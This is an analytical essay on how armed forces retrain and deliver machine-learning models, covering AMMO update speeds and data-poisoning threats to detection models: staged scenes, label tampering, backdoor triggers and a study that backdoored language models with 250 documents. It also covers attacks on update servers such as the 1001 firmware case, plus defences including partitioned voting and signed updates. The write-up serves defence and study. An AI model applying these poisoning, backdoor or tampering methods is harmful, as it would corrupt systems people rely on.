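The US Navy's Project AMMO provides the most detailed public figures on how fast an armed force can replace a model. Its underwater drones search the seabed with sonar, and onboard models help to tell mines from harmless objects such as fish traps. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, told Bloomberg in 2024 that recognising objects on a sandy floor differs from recognising them on rock or among debris. His colleague Alex Campbell said the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. When a fleet sails from one to the other, its models therefore receive different sonar data even if the mines are the same.

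Updates used to take about six months. Operators of a drone called Lionfish pulled out its software and mailed it to engineers, who later sent it back, according to Taylor (2024), who covered a talk by Defense Innovation Unit director Doug Beck for Military Embedded Systems. In 2022 the unit hired five companies to build a faster system. Its *Arize Ai* page lists the requirements: monitoring of models in use, efficient transfer of data off the drones, rapid retraining, and a way to prepare each new version for the drone's own hardware. The Navy can now send a new version to a drone when it surfaces, without lifting it out of the water.

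The Navy used the system at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed for an update fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. Verdict (2024) takes the same figures from the unit's own announcement. Ksiazek's figure for Bloomberg was less than a week.

The main supplier, Domino Data Lab, has published less consistent numbers. Its *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* reports that retraining went from 12 months to 6 days and delivery to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. In an undated Domino case study, both fell to two weeks. The two documents may describe different stages of the project, but the Defense Innovation Unit's figures are safer to use. Even these do not show whether the few days include collecting and labelling new sonar images, which is often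 the slow part.

The project has grown since the exercise. In 2025, Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that it had expanded beyond mines. In April 2026, while the United States was trying to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. As an example of what the contract might deliver, Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, told Reuters that drones with models trained to recognize Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year" (Military Times, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, 2026). The example was hypothetical, Robinson's company sells the product, and the Navy had not commented when the story appeared.

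None of these figures measures how fast a mine-detection model loses accuracy. The Navy needs updates partly because its ships move to new waters, and it usually knows where they are going before they sail. It can therefore collect pictures of the next seabed in advance, whereas a brigade cannot collect pictures of netting the enemy has not yet used. The software also lets the Navy monitor how its models perform in the field, so it may well have unpublished data on how fast they lose accuracy.

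### What a faster update is worth

AMMO's figures can still help to show how update time affects detection. Suppose an enemy makes a change every T days, and an army needs L days to field a version that deals with it, where L is smaller than T. If the old version loses d points of detection until then, the average loss over time is d × L/T. The table uses the 25 points from the netting example, with 6 days for a fast update, 20 days for the same update with two weeks of testing, and 180 days for the Navy's old method. The values of T are invented.

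| Days to field a new version | Average loss if the enemy changes every 60 days | Average loss if the enemy changes once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 8.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 180 | 25 points or more | 12.3 points |

Two weeks of testing lowers performance by 1 point on average if the enemy changes once a year, so it would be hard to justify skipping the tests. If the enemy changes every 60 days, the loss is nearly 6 points, and someone has to weigh that against the faults that testing would catch. The old six-month method is poor in both cases. With changes every 60 days, it would never catch up, because each new version would already be out of date when it arrived.

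An army can measure its own L, and AMMO has published something close to it. T is much harder to find. CSIS describes Ukraine's retraining as frequent and its need for fresh data as continuous, but doesn't quantify either. Zvook's team spends a week collecting recordings of a new drone, but that week is also part of L. For estimating T, it would be more useful to know how often new drones appear.

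Measurements of how quickly fielded models go out of date are scarce for practical reasons as well as secrecy. Someone would have to keep an old version running after a better one was available, and label fresh footage every week to check it. A military at war is unlikely to have labellers to spare for this. Missed vehicles are also hard to count, because usually no person saw them either.

An army that doesn't know T can still avoid updating on a fixed schedule. Hatherley describes three ways of managing updates. In conventional updating, engineers wait for users or an occasional audit to report a problem. In dynamic updating, they monitor the model all the time but release a new version only when there is a reason to. In continuous updating, they constantly feed new data back into the model. Dynamic updating suits jumps best, because engineers can leave a model alone in quiet months and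 act when its performance drops. Its weakness on a battlefield is again that the monitoring would have to include the vehicles the model missed.

### Following a target that the pilot has chosen

Guidance that locks on to a target is the most promising way to lengthen T by giving a model a task that changes slowly. The drone stores an image of the object the pilot has marked and uses it to follow the object as it moves. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, works this way.

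The pilot decides what the object is, so new types of vehicle and captured vehicles do not make the tracker less accurate. Decoys may fool the pilot, but a pilot who hears about a new decoy in the evening can look out for it the next morning. These are strong reasons to expect lock-on guidance to age more slowly than type recognition.

The tracker still depends on its surroundings. If a vehicle under a net blends into the trees behind it, the tracker has little to follow. Some products also use machine learning. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module for $50 to $100, uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to manage the flight, and a separate neural network to refine the target's outline. That network could need retraining if targets' outlines change.

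Reports from the field are mixed. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h, but *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones, but small front-line drones had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

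These failures come from an immature technology and don't show that lock-on guidance ages. A tracker that loses as many moving targets in its first month as it does a year later is poor, but it has not gone out of date. Neither CSIS nor the Institute for the Study of War compares the same tracker at two dates, so the case for slow ageing rests on how the method works. The reports are from 2025 or earlier, so current products may be better.

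The advantage of leaving target identification to the pilot may be temporary, because companies want to automate that too. The Fourth Law is testing software that identifies targets by itself, and hopes that pilots will eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Such a drone would again need a model that recognises types of target, and that model would need updating.

Meanwhile, both armies have found a way to operate drones without a guidance model. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot interrupt. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, so engineers have no model to retrain.

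### Large pre-trained models

To make a model general enough that it rarely needs retraining, developers first train a large vision model on a varied collection of images, perhaps hundreds of millions, and then fine-tune it on a small number of military ones. The first collection already includes many images of snow, jungle and rubble.

Of the three kinds of shift, a broad model should help most with changed inputs, like those that lowered Maven's score by 40 points in the Philippines. It would do little about changed class frequencies, because handling those means deciding how many alerts to accept. It cannot fix changed meaning, because old pictures cannot show that the enemy captured a particular tank last week. It may help partly against netting, since a net may leave enough of a truck uncovered for the model to recognize it, but the enemy can also buy better nets.

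Ukrainian practice so far gives this idea limited support. Many engineers there build on open-source vision models but still retrain them often. Pre-training has made updates easier, but nothing in CSIS's account suggests it has made them rare. The Avengers' small models were also more accurate than a single model, which counts against the idea, though CSIS does not say how large that model was or what data it was trained on.

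But a model that starts out more accurate does not necessarily age more slowly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model finds 85% of vehicles when it is current and 60% after the enemy changes something, while a large pre-trained model finds 80% and then 70%. The small model does better on average as long as it is out of date for less than a third of the time. If the enemy changes something every 60 days, the army would have to field each new version within 20 days of the change. An army with slower updates would do better with the large model, if that model fits on the drone.

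This may explain part of the disagreement between people who favour small models and those who favour general ones. Ukraine's engineers work close to the front and can replace a model quickly, so they lose little by choosing one that ages fast. A navy whose drones spend weeks out of reach might reasonably choose differently. To find out which side is right, someone would have to run both kinds of model, unchanged, on footage from before and after a known change. The Avengers' labelling rules cover season, resolution and other details of each recording, so their archive would be a good place to try it.

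## Whether an enemy can corrupt the retraining data

Retraining on combat footage is unusual because the enemy stages part of what the sensors record. Enemy soldiers know that a drone may be filming when they decide where to park their vehicles, what to cover them with and which ones to leave in the open. Some of that footage then goes into training the next version of the model.

Antivirus companies are in a similar position, because people who write malware can upload files to the services these companies learn from. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes a malware classifier that has to keep up with new threats. A second program picks out the files that differ most from the training data, a person may inspect them, and they go into the next training set. An attacker can therefore make a file more likely to be selected by making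 it unusual on purpose. An army also favors unusual data when it searches its footage for the first pictures of a new kind of net.

### Poisoning and evasion

Popular military writing often confuses data poisoning with evasion, which fools a finished model. For example, a U.S. Naval Institute article lists Google's software mistaking a turtle for a rifle as a real example of data poisoning. This was evasion, because researchers made a replica turtle with a surface pattern designed to mislead a classifier that Google had already trained, and they did not touch its training data.

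The article also describes a true example of poisoning, a possible attack that students at Texas A&M investigated. An attacker adds a faint pattern to some of the stop signs in a training set, so that a self-driving car learns to associate the pattern with stopping. Later the attacker puts the same pattern on a speed-limit sign, and the car brakes on the motorway.

An army needs to know whether it is facing evasion or poisoning, because retraining often fixes evasion but is also how poisoned data gets into the model. If it mistakes a paint scheme that fools the model for poisoned data, it may slow its updates when it should speed them up.

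### What the attacker wants from training

Training is a search for the weights that produce the smallest errors on the training data. A poisoner chooses some of that data so that the search ends at weights that suit the poisoner. This is a two-level optimisation, because the attacker's search has the engineers' search inside it:

Choose P to maximise A(W), where W = argmin L(w, D ∪ P)

Here D is the clean data and P is the corrupted data, which the attacker can choose only within limits, such as a maximum number of pictures. L is the total error that a model with weights w makes on both sets together, and "argmin" means the weights at which that error is smallest. The engineers carry out this inner search when they train the model, without knowing that P is there. A measures how well the resulting weights W achieve the attacker's goal.

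The definition of A depends on the attacker's aim. For general degradation, A is the number of errors on all pictures. For a targeted error, A counts only mistakes about one chosen kind of object, such as a particular air-defence vehicle, and the attacker wants everything else to stay accurate. For a backdoor, A increases with errors on pictures that contain the trigger, the chosen pattern that sets off the fault, and decreases with errors on pictures without it.

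Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers general degradation the easiest of these to carry out. It should also be the easiest to notice in a laboratory. On a battlefield it might pass for ordinary ageing, since accuracy drops for many reasons unrelated to an attack. In one of his hypothetical examples, a backdoor makes a satellite-image model classify any ship painted with a certain symbol as friendly.

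Attackers rarely solve the formula exactly, because they would have to retrain the model for every version of P they considered. Some fix the trigger and the false labels in advance, and ordinary training then teaches the model to link the two. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a coffee mug as the trigger. Others train their own substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that what works on it also works on the real one.

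### Staged scenes and decoys

To stage a scene, an enemy only needs to control a piece of ground that the army's drones film. Predicting the result is harder, because the enemy would have to guess whether anyone will select the footage for training and what a labeller will call the object in it.

Decoys can corrupt training data even if the enemy doesn't intend it, because they are made to fool people and can fool the people who label the data. If a labeller marks an inflatable decoy as a tank, the next version of the model learns to send drones at inflatables. If the labeller mistakes a real vehicle for a decoy, the next version learns to ignore vehicles like it.

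The harm staged pictures do depends on how many genuine pictures of the same thing the army has. Twelve staged images make up only 0.12% of a training set of 10,000, but if the army has only a dozen genuine pictures of a new screen, as it might in the first week, they would be half of the model's examples of it. Staging therefore helps the enemy most when the army is in the greatest hurry to retrain.

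An enemy could also corrupt the data by staging scenes that labellers label correctly, which researchers call a clean-label attack. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, tested one on detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points. In their scenario, an attacker attaches an object to a few cars, which labellers correctly mark as cars. The detector learns to treat the object as a sign of a car, and later reports a car when a pedestrian or cyclist has the object.

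Parsons and Li simulated the object in 16 of 3,260 training frames, then retrained an existing detector on the whole set, much as an army updates a model. When pedestrians and cyclists had the object with them, the retrained detector mistook 73% of them for cars. When Parsons and Li repeated the experiment with a random cluster of points of the same size, the figure was 42%. The attacker needed only public driving data and a surrogate model, with no knowledge of the detector itself.

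This is the closest published experiment to an enemy staging scenes for a drone, but it is weak evidence that such an attack would work in the field. Nobody built the object, which began as a ball of points two metres across, and Parsons and Li ran the training only once. On a second detector, with 10% of the frames poisoned and a looser definition of success, the designed object did worse than the random one, at 47.5% against 56.5%. It did better when they counted only confident detections. Their main comparison also did not test an unpoisoned detector on the same object. The random cluster made the first detector miss every real pedestrian and cyclist, so some of the effect may be evasion.

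The detector's accuracy score on ordinary scenes also fell by about 6 points, to 57.5, after the attack. A routine test might catch that drop, though the extra training alone may have caused part of it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, finds that clean-label attacks usually need more elaborate optimisation, inside knowledge or surrogate data.

A trigger must also work at different distances and angles. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with a small patch in the top left corner, then moved the patch to 144 positions across the image. On average, the backdoor worked about 4% of the time. They got better results by training with the mug at many sizes, positions and angles, but they did this by editing the training pictures and their labels. *CIS-BA* (2025) also reports that triggers added by editing images lose force in real scenes.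 Staged objects may have an advantage, because a drone circling a real vehicle films it at many sizes and angles without any editing.

An enemy can also target the way some systems select their training data. In active learning, the model picks the unlabelled pictures it would gain most from, and people label them. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies backdoors in this setting, where the attacker cannot change labels and has to get past the human labellers. Ukraine may not use active learning to find the newest camouflage in its footage, but searching for unusual pictures by any method still gives the enemy a hint about what to stage.

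### Interference with labelling

An attacker who wants to change labels must control a labeller, the labelling software or the files it produces. It also helps to know the labelling rules and how often someone checks the work. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the researchers acted as the attacker. They filmed volunteers, some wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online, and drew a box around every person except those in the shirt. A detector trained on these labels would learn to overlook anyone wearing it.

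Even a small share of false labels can have a large effect. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned, 78% with 2%, and 90% with 50%. Most of the increase came at low poisoning rates, so a few dishonest labellers might do nearly as much harm as many.

However, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that earlier researchers had overstated how well such attacks work. An object detector can report two things in the same place, and a poisoned one often reports both the false class and the true one. On COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs, an older attack made three detectors report the false class more than 99% of the time, but they still reported the true class in 45% to 76% of cases. A drone operator might therefore see both "tractor" and "tank" labels on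 the same vehicle and check it again.

Making objects disappear was also unreliable. One method worked 29% of the time on one detector, 44% on another and 98% on a third. Poisoning more of the data often either failed to help or reduced the detector's ordinary accuracy enough for someone to notice. When Dunnett and colleagues also changed the training procedure, penalizing right answers whenever the trigger was present, objects disappeared about 97–98% of the time on all three detectors.

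This weakness in the older attacks is not a reliable defense. In a test on traffic signs, an attack that changed only the labels made YOLOv5, a popular detector, report the false class 97% of the time, and the detector still found the true class in only 3% of cases. In photographs of real signs carrying the trigger, the figures were 82% and 22%. An enemy who controls only the labels would also want to know which detector the army uses, because the backdoor might be excellent on one and poor on another.

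Ukraine's labellers have included volunteers and private firms, which makes it harder to vet all of them. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that if 3–5% of labellers were hostile and coordinated, they could significantly change a model. He is extrapolating from careless workers to malicious ones, and military labellers are a different group, but his range is reasonable for planning.

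A simple precaution is to have three people label each picture and take the majority answer. If 5% of labellers are hostile and a computer assigns pictures at random, the share of pictures with a hostile majority falls from 5% with one labeller each to about 0.7% with three. Random assignment matters because, Hershkovitz warns, malicious workers pick the items they want to corrupt. Using three labellers takes three times the labour, and Ukraine's ministry was already short of labellers.

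### Tampering with stored data

An intruder in the computers that store the data, or an insider with a password, depends less on luck than an enemy who stages scenes. Either attacker must control an account or a machine and know which files the engineers will use next. They could then alter the pictures, the labels and perhaps the validation dataset, which could let a corrupted model pass its test. Smith and Ingram judge that attackers with this kind of access often find using it more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, many of which may fail outside the laboratory.

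The most reliable result from Dunnett and colleagues also requires access to the computers or people that run the training, because the attacker has to change the training procedure. On this evidence, guarding the training computers should come before elaborate defences against staged scenes.

The Avengers confine training to a protected ministry environment. This leaves fewer copies of the data for an intruder to find, but one successful intrusion could affect every company that trains there. For this reason, the U.S. Naval Institute article advises armed forces not to share datasets between projects, though it admits that separate collections would cost far more. Ukraine has instead opened its footage to allies. This is probably sensible for a country at war, because few companies could collect such footage themselves, and a correction to a shared archive can also reach all of them.

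The article also recommends hiding how an army collects its data. This is much less useful at the front, where enemy soldiers can see the drone overhead, than it might be in a laboratory.

### Public datasets and pre-trained models

An attacker without access to military computers may still be able to tamper with the material that developers download from the internet. The attacker needs to control an online source and have a good guess about who will use it. The makers of the recognition module ZIR and many other Ukrainian developers build on such material. Hershkovitz describes how someone might edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy goes to model developers, or buy an expired web address that other pages still cite and change its content.

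Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), tested the long-held assumption that poisoning a language model requires control of a fixed share of its training text. For the largest models, that share would be an impractical amount of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

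Training on 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

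If detectors behave the same way, diluting the poison in a bigger archive would not protect an army, but the result does not show that detectors do. Parsons and Li used only 16 frames but did not vary the size of the training set, so their figures don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned frames matters.

The experiment has other limits. Gibberish is easy to learn, and a subtler fault might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors would survive the later training that makes a language model safe and useful. A different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, grew weaker when they continued training on clean text. These experiments don't establish Hershkovitz's claim that a few hundred poisoned samples can create backdoors that persist through fine-tuning.

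A tainted pre-trained model is more dangerous than a tainted dataset because its maker controlled the whole training procedure. Dunnett and colleagues tried to clean backdoored traffic-sign detectors by fine-tuning them on 50 or 100 clean images. In most cases, the attack that hid objects from the detectors still worked more than 40% of the time. An army would retrain on far more images, which might remove more of the backdoor, but that isn't a safe assumption.

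Smith and Ingram add two risks. In early 2024, researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These carried ordinary malware that could run on a developer's computer, so they were dangerous even if nobody put them on a drone. Other researchers have built models whose harmful behavior appears only after engineers compress them to fit a small computer, as they routinely do for drones.

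### Repeated updates

It is unclear whether frequent retraining helps an attacker who poisons the data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning because they don't depend on one fixed dataset. It also lists slow poisoning over many cycles as a subject for future research. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) observes that existing attacks on continual learning, in which a model learns from a stream of new data, are all designed to make the model forget. Untampered data can also make a new version worse at recognizing bare trucks, as in the netting example, so engineers might never suspect an attack.

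The risk from poisoned footage depends on whether engineers keep old batches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of weekly batches contain effective poison. If engineers train each version only on the latest batch, about 1% of versions are bad, and each is used for a week. If they keep every batch and retrain on the whole archive, the chance that it contains poison grows to 41% after a year. Few armies would throw old footage away, so they need a way to remove a flight from the archive when they learn that it was staged.

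Fast updates also give the enemy fast feedback. If drones start ignoring a certain vehicle a week after the enemy staged it, the enemy can tell that the trick worked and repeat it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies such attackers, who adjust their poisoned data as the model changes.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, each participant retrains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changes in its weights to a server, which averages them. Companies and brigades could then learn from each other's footage without sharing it, and an enemy who intercepted the traffic would get no pictures. Small drones lack the computing power for this, so the participants would more likely be depots or larger vehicles.

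The drawback is that nobody at the server can look at the data behind a change. Suppose 50 depots take part and 49 of them send a change of +0.1 to a certain weight. An enemy who has taken over the fiftieth sends −20. The average is about −0.3, so the weight falls even though 49 depots sent an increase. If the server takes the median instead, the change is +0.1 whatever the fiftieth depot sends.

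A careful attacker would send changes that look plausible and push the model a little each time. Rejecting everything unusual would also block useful changes in war. The first brigade to meet a new kind of net will send changes unlike anyone else's, and a server that accepts only changes similar to the majority's will discard information the other brigades need.

Researchers have begun to address this for drones. *TASER* (2026) is about suppressing backdoors in swarms that train together without a central server. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) addresses backdoors in models that detect false satellite-navigation signals.

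### Known cases

Hershkovitz presents four real-world cases of data poisoning, all civilian. In 2016, internet users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it. The other cases are manipulation of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, a pro-Russian network called Pravda that places material where language models may pick it up, and a study of how false records could mislead a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The warfarin case was research, not an attack on patients. Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" but also writes that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical.

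None of these cases or the experiments above involved a model in military use. The lack of a public military example proves little, because the attacker would want to keep a working backdoor secret and the victim would not want to advertise the damage. Even when the trigger appears, the crew just sees a drone miss a truck, which happens every day, and has no reason to blame the training data.

Suppose that, if enemies had been poisoning military models, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the public would have heard about it by now. The lack of public reports would then be 90% as likely with poisoning as without it, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of poisoning should lower that only to about 47%. The lack of reports also doesn't support claims that poisoning is common.

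### Keeping poison out

The cheapest defence is to record the drone, flight, place, time and labeller for each picture, along with every model version trained on it. These records reveal files that an intruder has added or swapped, unless the intruder can also rewrite the records. They cannot reveal a staged scene, because the recording is genuine. But once a crew finds out that a "tank" was a rubber decoy, engineers can use the records to remove every picture of it and retrain the affected versions.

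Cross-checking sensors works better against staging. A thermal camera can reveal a cold decoy, and an object that is hard to identify with LiDAR may be obvious in a photograph. The enemy can heat its decoys, but that makes each one more expensive. Many cheap drones carry only one camera, so an army might have to check a sample of its footage with better-equipped aircraft.

Filtering means searching the data for pictures that do not belong and leaving them out. Checking labels against pictures can catch crude tampering but not clean-label poison, where the labels are correct. To find that, defenders have to look for odd patterns in how the model represents the pictures internally. The greater difficulty is that the first genuine pictures of new camouflage are also odd, so a strict filter would remove pictures the model needs to stay up to date.

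Engineers can avoid some of this by holding back data from suspect flights instead of deleting it. A later flight or a strike may show whether a vehicle was real. In the earlier netting example, where a change lowered detection by 25 points, delaying the whole update by three days would reduce detection by 1.25 points on average if the enemy changed something every 60 days. Holding back only the doubtful data should usually reduce it less, unless that data includes most of the pictures of the new nets.

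Partitioning the training data limits the damage from poison that nobody spots. Engineers divide the data into, say, 50 parts and train one model on each. The models then vote on every new picture. A corrupted item is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 36 models vote "tank" and 14 vote "truck", ten changed votes would make the result 26 to 24, and "tank" would still win. The enemy would need eleven corrupted items, all in different parts, to force a tie and twelve to reverse the result.

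This holds however the enemy designs the poisoned data, because the calculation assumes that a corrupted model votes exactly as the enemy wants. But the protection is weaker for pictures on which the vote is close. If the vote is 27 to 23, two corrupted items are enough for a tie.

Engineers must keep all frames from one flight in the same part. A drone that circles a staged vehicle for a minute at 25 frames a second records 1,500 frames of it. If engineers scatter these at random, each part receives about 30, and a single staged vehicle could corrupt all 50 models. If they keep each flight together, ten corrupted flights can corrupt at most ten models, which is too few to reverse a 36–14 vote. Several flights over the same vehicle should also share a part, and no labeller should work on more than one part.

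Regular updates make corrupted flights harder to count. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* points out that earlier work on such guarantees dealt with attackers who poison a fixed dataset all at once. An army that keeps its old footage would have to count corrupted flights across the whole archive, and the number can only grow until someone finds and removes them.

The method also makes each model less accurate. If 10,000 pictures are split 50 ways, each model learns from only 200, and weaker models disagree more, which narrows the voting margins. Fifty models are too many to run on a cheap drone, but an army could run them on computers in the rear, compare their votes with the answers of the single model it plans to send out, and look closely at any picture on which they differ. If all 50 start from the same pre-trained model, though, the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in that model,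 because one corrupted file could change every vote.

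## Whether the delivery of updates can be protected

After engineers have cleaned their data and trained a good version of a model, the model file still has to reach the drone. An enemy who can alter, replace or hold back that file on the way does not need to stage scenes or bribe labellers to corrupt the training data.

### From the build server to the drone

An update to a drone's truck-recognition model might pass through a build server, a computer that assembles finished software. The server compresses the model's weights to fit the drone's chip and packages them with the program that runs them. An intruder on this server can alter the file before anyone signs it, and everyone who handles the file afterwards will take it for the original. Russian hackers did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. In 2020, investigators discovered that the company had been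 signing and sending out updates containing malicious code, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed them.

Other companies may supply parts of the package. The recognition module's maker supplies camera software, the drone's manufacturer supplies the flight controls, and both probably use open-source components that volunteers maintain. If one of these parts is faulty, or if the module's maker built on a tainted pre-trained model, version 42 will contain the fault.

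The package then goes to an update server, which passes it to depots and workshops, or directly to equipment with a permanent data link. An enemy who compromises the server can do a lot of harm quickly, since one server may supply every drone in the army.

Drones without a data link get their updates from a terminal, usually a technician's laptop. Units with no network depend on couriers to bring updates on memory cards or USB sticks. Jamming can't stop a courier, and a corrupted card affects only the equipment it is plugged into. But cards get lost and copied, and they can carry malware into a laptop that has never been online. Old cards also accumulate in workshops, so a technician may install an outdated version by mistake.

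### The attack on the 1001 servers

In July 2025, someone attacked a similar chain on the Russian side. The target was "1001", a modified version of the firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) for drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It is not a machine-learning model. *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, by the Russian cybersecurity expert Oleg Shakirov, gives the fullest account of the attack, though much of it is based on what the developers wrote on Telegram.

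The developers are a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. In summer 2023 they released the first version for the DJI Mavic 3, a small quadcopter that both armies use. The firmware removes DJI's limits on how high, how far and where the drone can fly. It also switches off a signal that drone detectors can pick up, and lets the drone fly without satellite navigation so that false signals can't mislead it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that it also allows larger batteries. The firmware had reached version 53 by the time of the attack, which works out to about one release every two weeks if the developers numbered them in sequence.

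The group supplied service centres with specially prepared laptops, which it calls terminals, instead of putting its 1001 firmware online for anyone to download. Technicians at the centres used the terminals to install the firmware on drones soldiers brought in. The terminals received new versions from a remote server. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres, some close to the front. Shakirov thinks the group chose this arrangement to keep 1001 away from civilians and Ukrainians, although there were occasional reports of leaked copies.

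The attackers got into the servers, used them to display a false message on the terminals, and then switched the servers off. The false message is the most worrying detail, because it means whoever controlled the servers could send at least some content to the laptops that technicians connect to drones.

The developers said that the attackers had not compromised the firmware, and called the risk of hidden malicious code "extremely low". They later checked the firmware that centres had installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. This is good evidence for that week, but intruders sometimes stay in a system for months before doing anything visible. The developers were also judging their own security, and neither Shakirov nor The Record mentions a check by anyone else.

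The developers told operators to disconnect their terminals anyway, in case the attackers still had access to them. A terminal writes software to every drone that a technician plugs in, so an enemy who controlled one might alter drones even if the file on the server was clean. The precaution was sensible, but it also finished the disruption the attackers had begun, because terminals can't receive new versions while disconnected or install them while idle.

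The developers claimed that about 200,000 drones had received 1001 by March 2025, and the service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov calculates from these and earlier claims that the centres were modifying 500 to 560 drones a day, or one or two per centre, which he finds plausible. The analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier figure of 90,000 because it was impossible to verify. The totals might also count drones more than once if they came back for newer versions. At 500 a day, a ten-day stoppage would have delayed 5,000 drones, but neither account gives its actual length. Drones that already had 1001 could keep flying, and soldiers had other ways to modify new ones.

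Nobody had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote. He considers Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess, partly because of a similar attack in February 2024 on COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort. COS Project's users could not update their drone controllers during that attack. Both Ukrainian military intelligence and a group called the IT Army of Ukraine took credit. They apparently flooded the servers with traffic, which can block updates without a break-in.

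The lesson applies to machine learning because a model's weights are also delivered as a file that a server sends to a laptop and a technician writes to a drone. The developers of 1001 could check for changes in the firmware their centres had installed, and engineers can compare a file of weights with the original just as easily. Tampering would be harder to detect if the attackers had altered the original, because nobody can spot changed weights by reading through millions of them, whereas a programmer reading firmware code may notice lines that do not belong.

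### The claimed attack on Gaskar

An attack on a manufacturer could reach the file before anyone signs it. Later in July 2025, two Ukrainian volunteer groups, the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance and BO Team, said they had broken into the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group and destroyed terabytes of technical data. According to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025), Ukraine's military intelligence agency confirmed that it took part. It claimed that the operation had paralysed Gaskar's accounting, production software and internet systems, and that Ukraine's forces now had the company's design documents and source code. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance predicted that "thousands of drones" would reach the front late.

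The Record could not verify these claims. Gaskar told a Russian news channel that there had been "an attempted attack" and that its facilities had not stopped working. The hackers published samples of the data, including what they said were scans of employees' passports. If the samples are genuine, they support the claim that someone got in but do not show that production stopped.

The reported claims do not include altered software on finished drones. But an intruder who can destroy files on production computers can often change them too. A secretly altered model could have been more useful to Ukraine than a destroyed one, because Gaskar would have kept delivering it.

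### What a signature proves

The basic protection is a signed update. Its cryptographic signature lets a device check who issued the file and whether anyone has altered it since. To sign version 42, the developer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. The developer then uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the hash.

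The drone holds a matching public key. It calculates the hash of the file it receives and uses this key to check that the signature fits. An enemy without the private key cannot, in practice, make a signature that fits a different file. The drone has to run this check itself, because an enemy who controls the laptop could skip a check that runs there.

Signatures would make it much harder for attackers like those who broke into the 1001 servers to pass off their own software as genuine, unless the private key was stored on the same servers. Signatures would not stop anyone from switching the servers off.

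A signature also stays valid after the file is out of date, so an enemy who kept a copy of version 38 can send it to the drones again. This is a replay attack, and against a model it can work almost as well as a forgery. In the earlier netting example, restoring the old version would lower detection from 84% to 60% without the enemy writing any software.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a public specification for update systems meant to stay partly protected even after an intruder takes over a server or steals a key. Justin Cappos of New York University and colleagues developed it, and the Linux Foundation's cloud-computing branch hosts it. Its central idea is to divide the power to approve an update among four roles, each with its own keys.

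The root role specifies which keys are valid for the other roles. Its keys stay offline, perhaps in safes in different buildings, and the army can require three out of five key holders to sign any change. The targets role signs the list of approved files, with the length and hash of each. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together. Without this record, an enemy could give a drone the new model with the old camera software. If the old software prepares pictures differently from the way the new model requires, the model will make mistakes even though both files are genuine. The timestamp role signs a short statement, perhaps daily, identifying the latest snapshot.

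A drone module looking for version 42 would go through the following steps:

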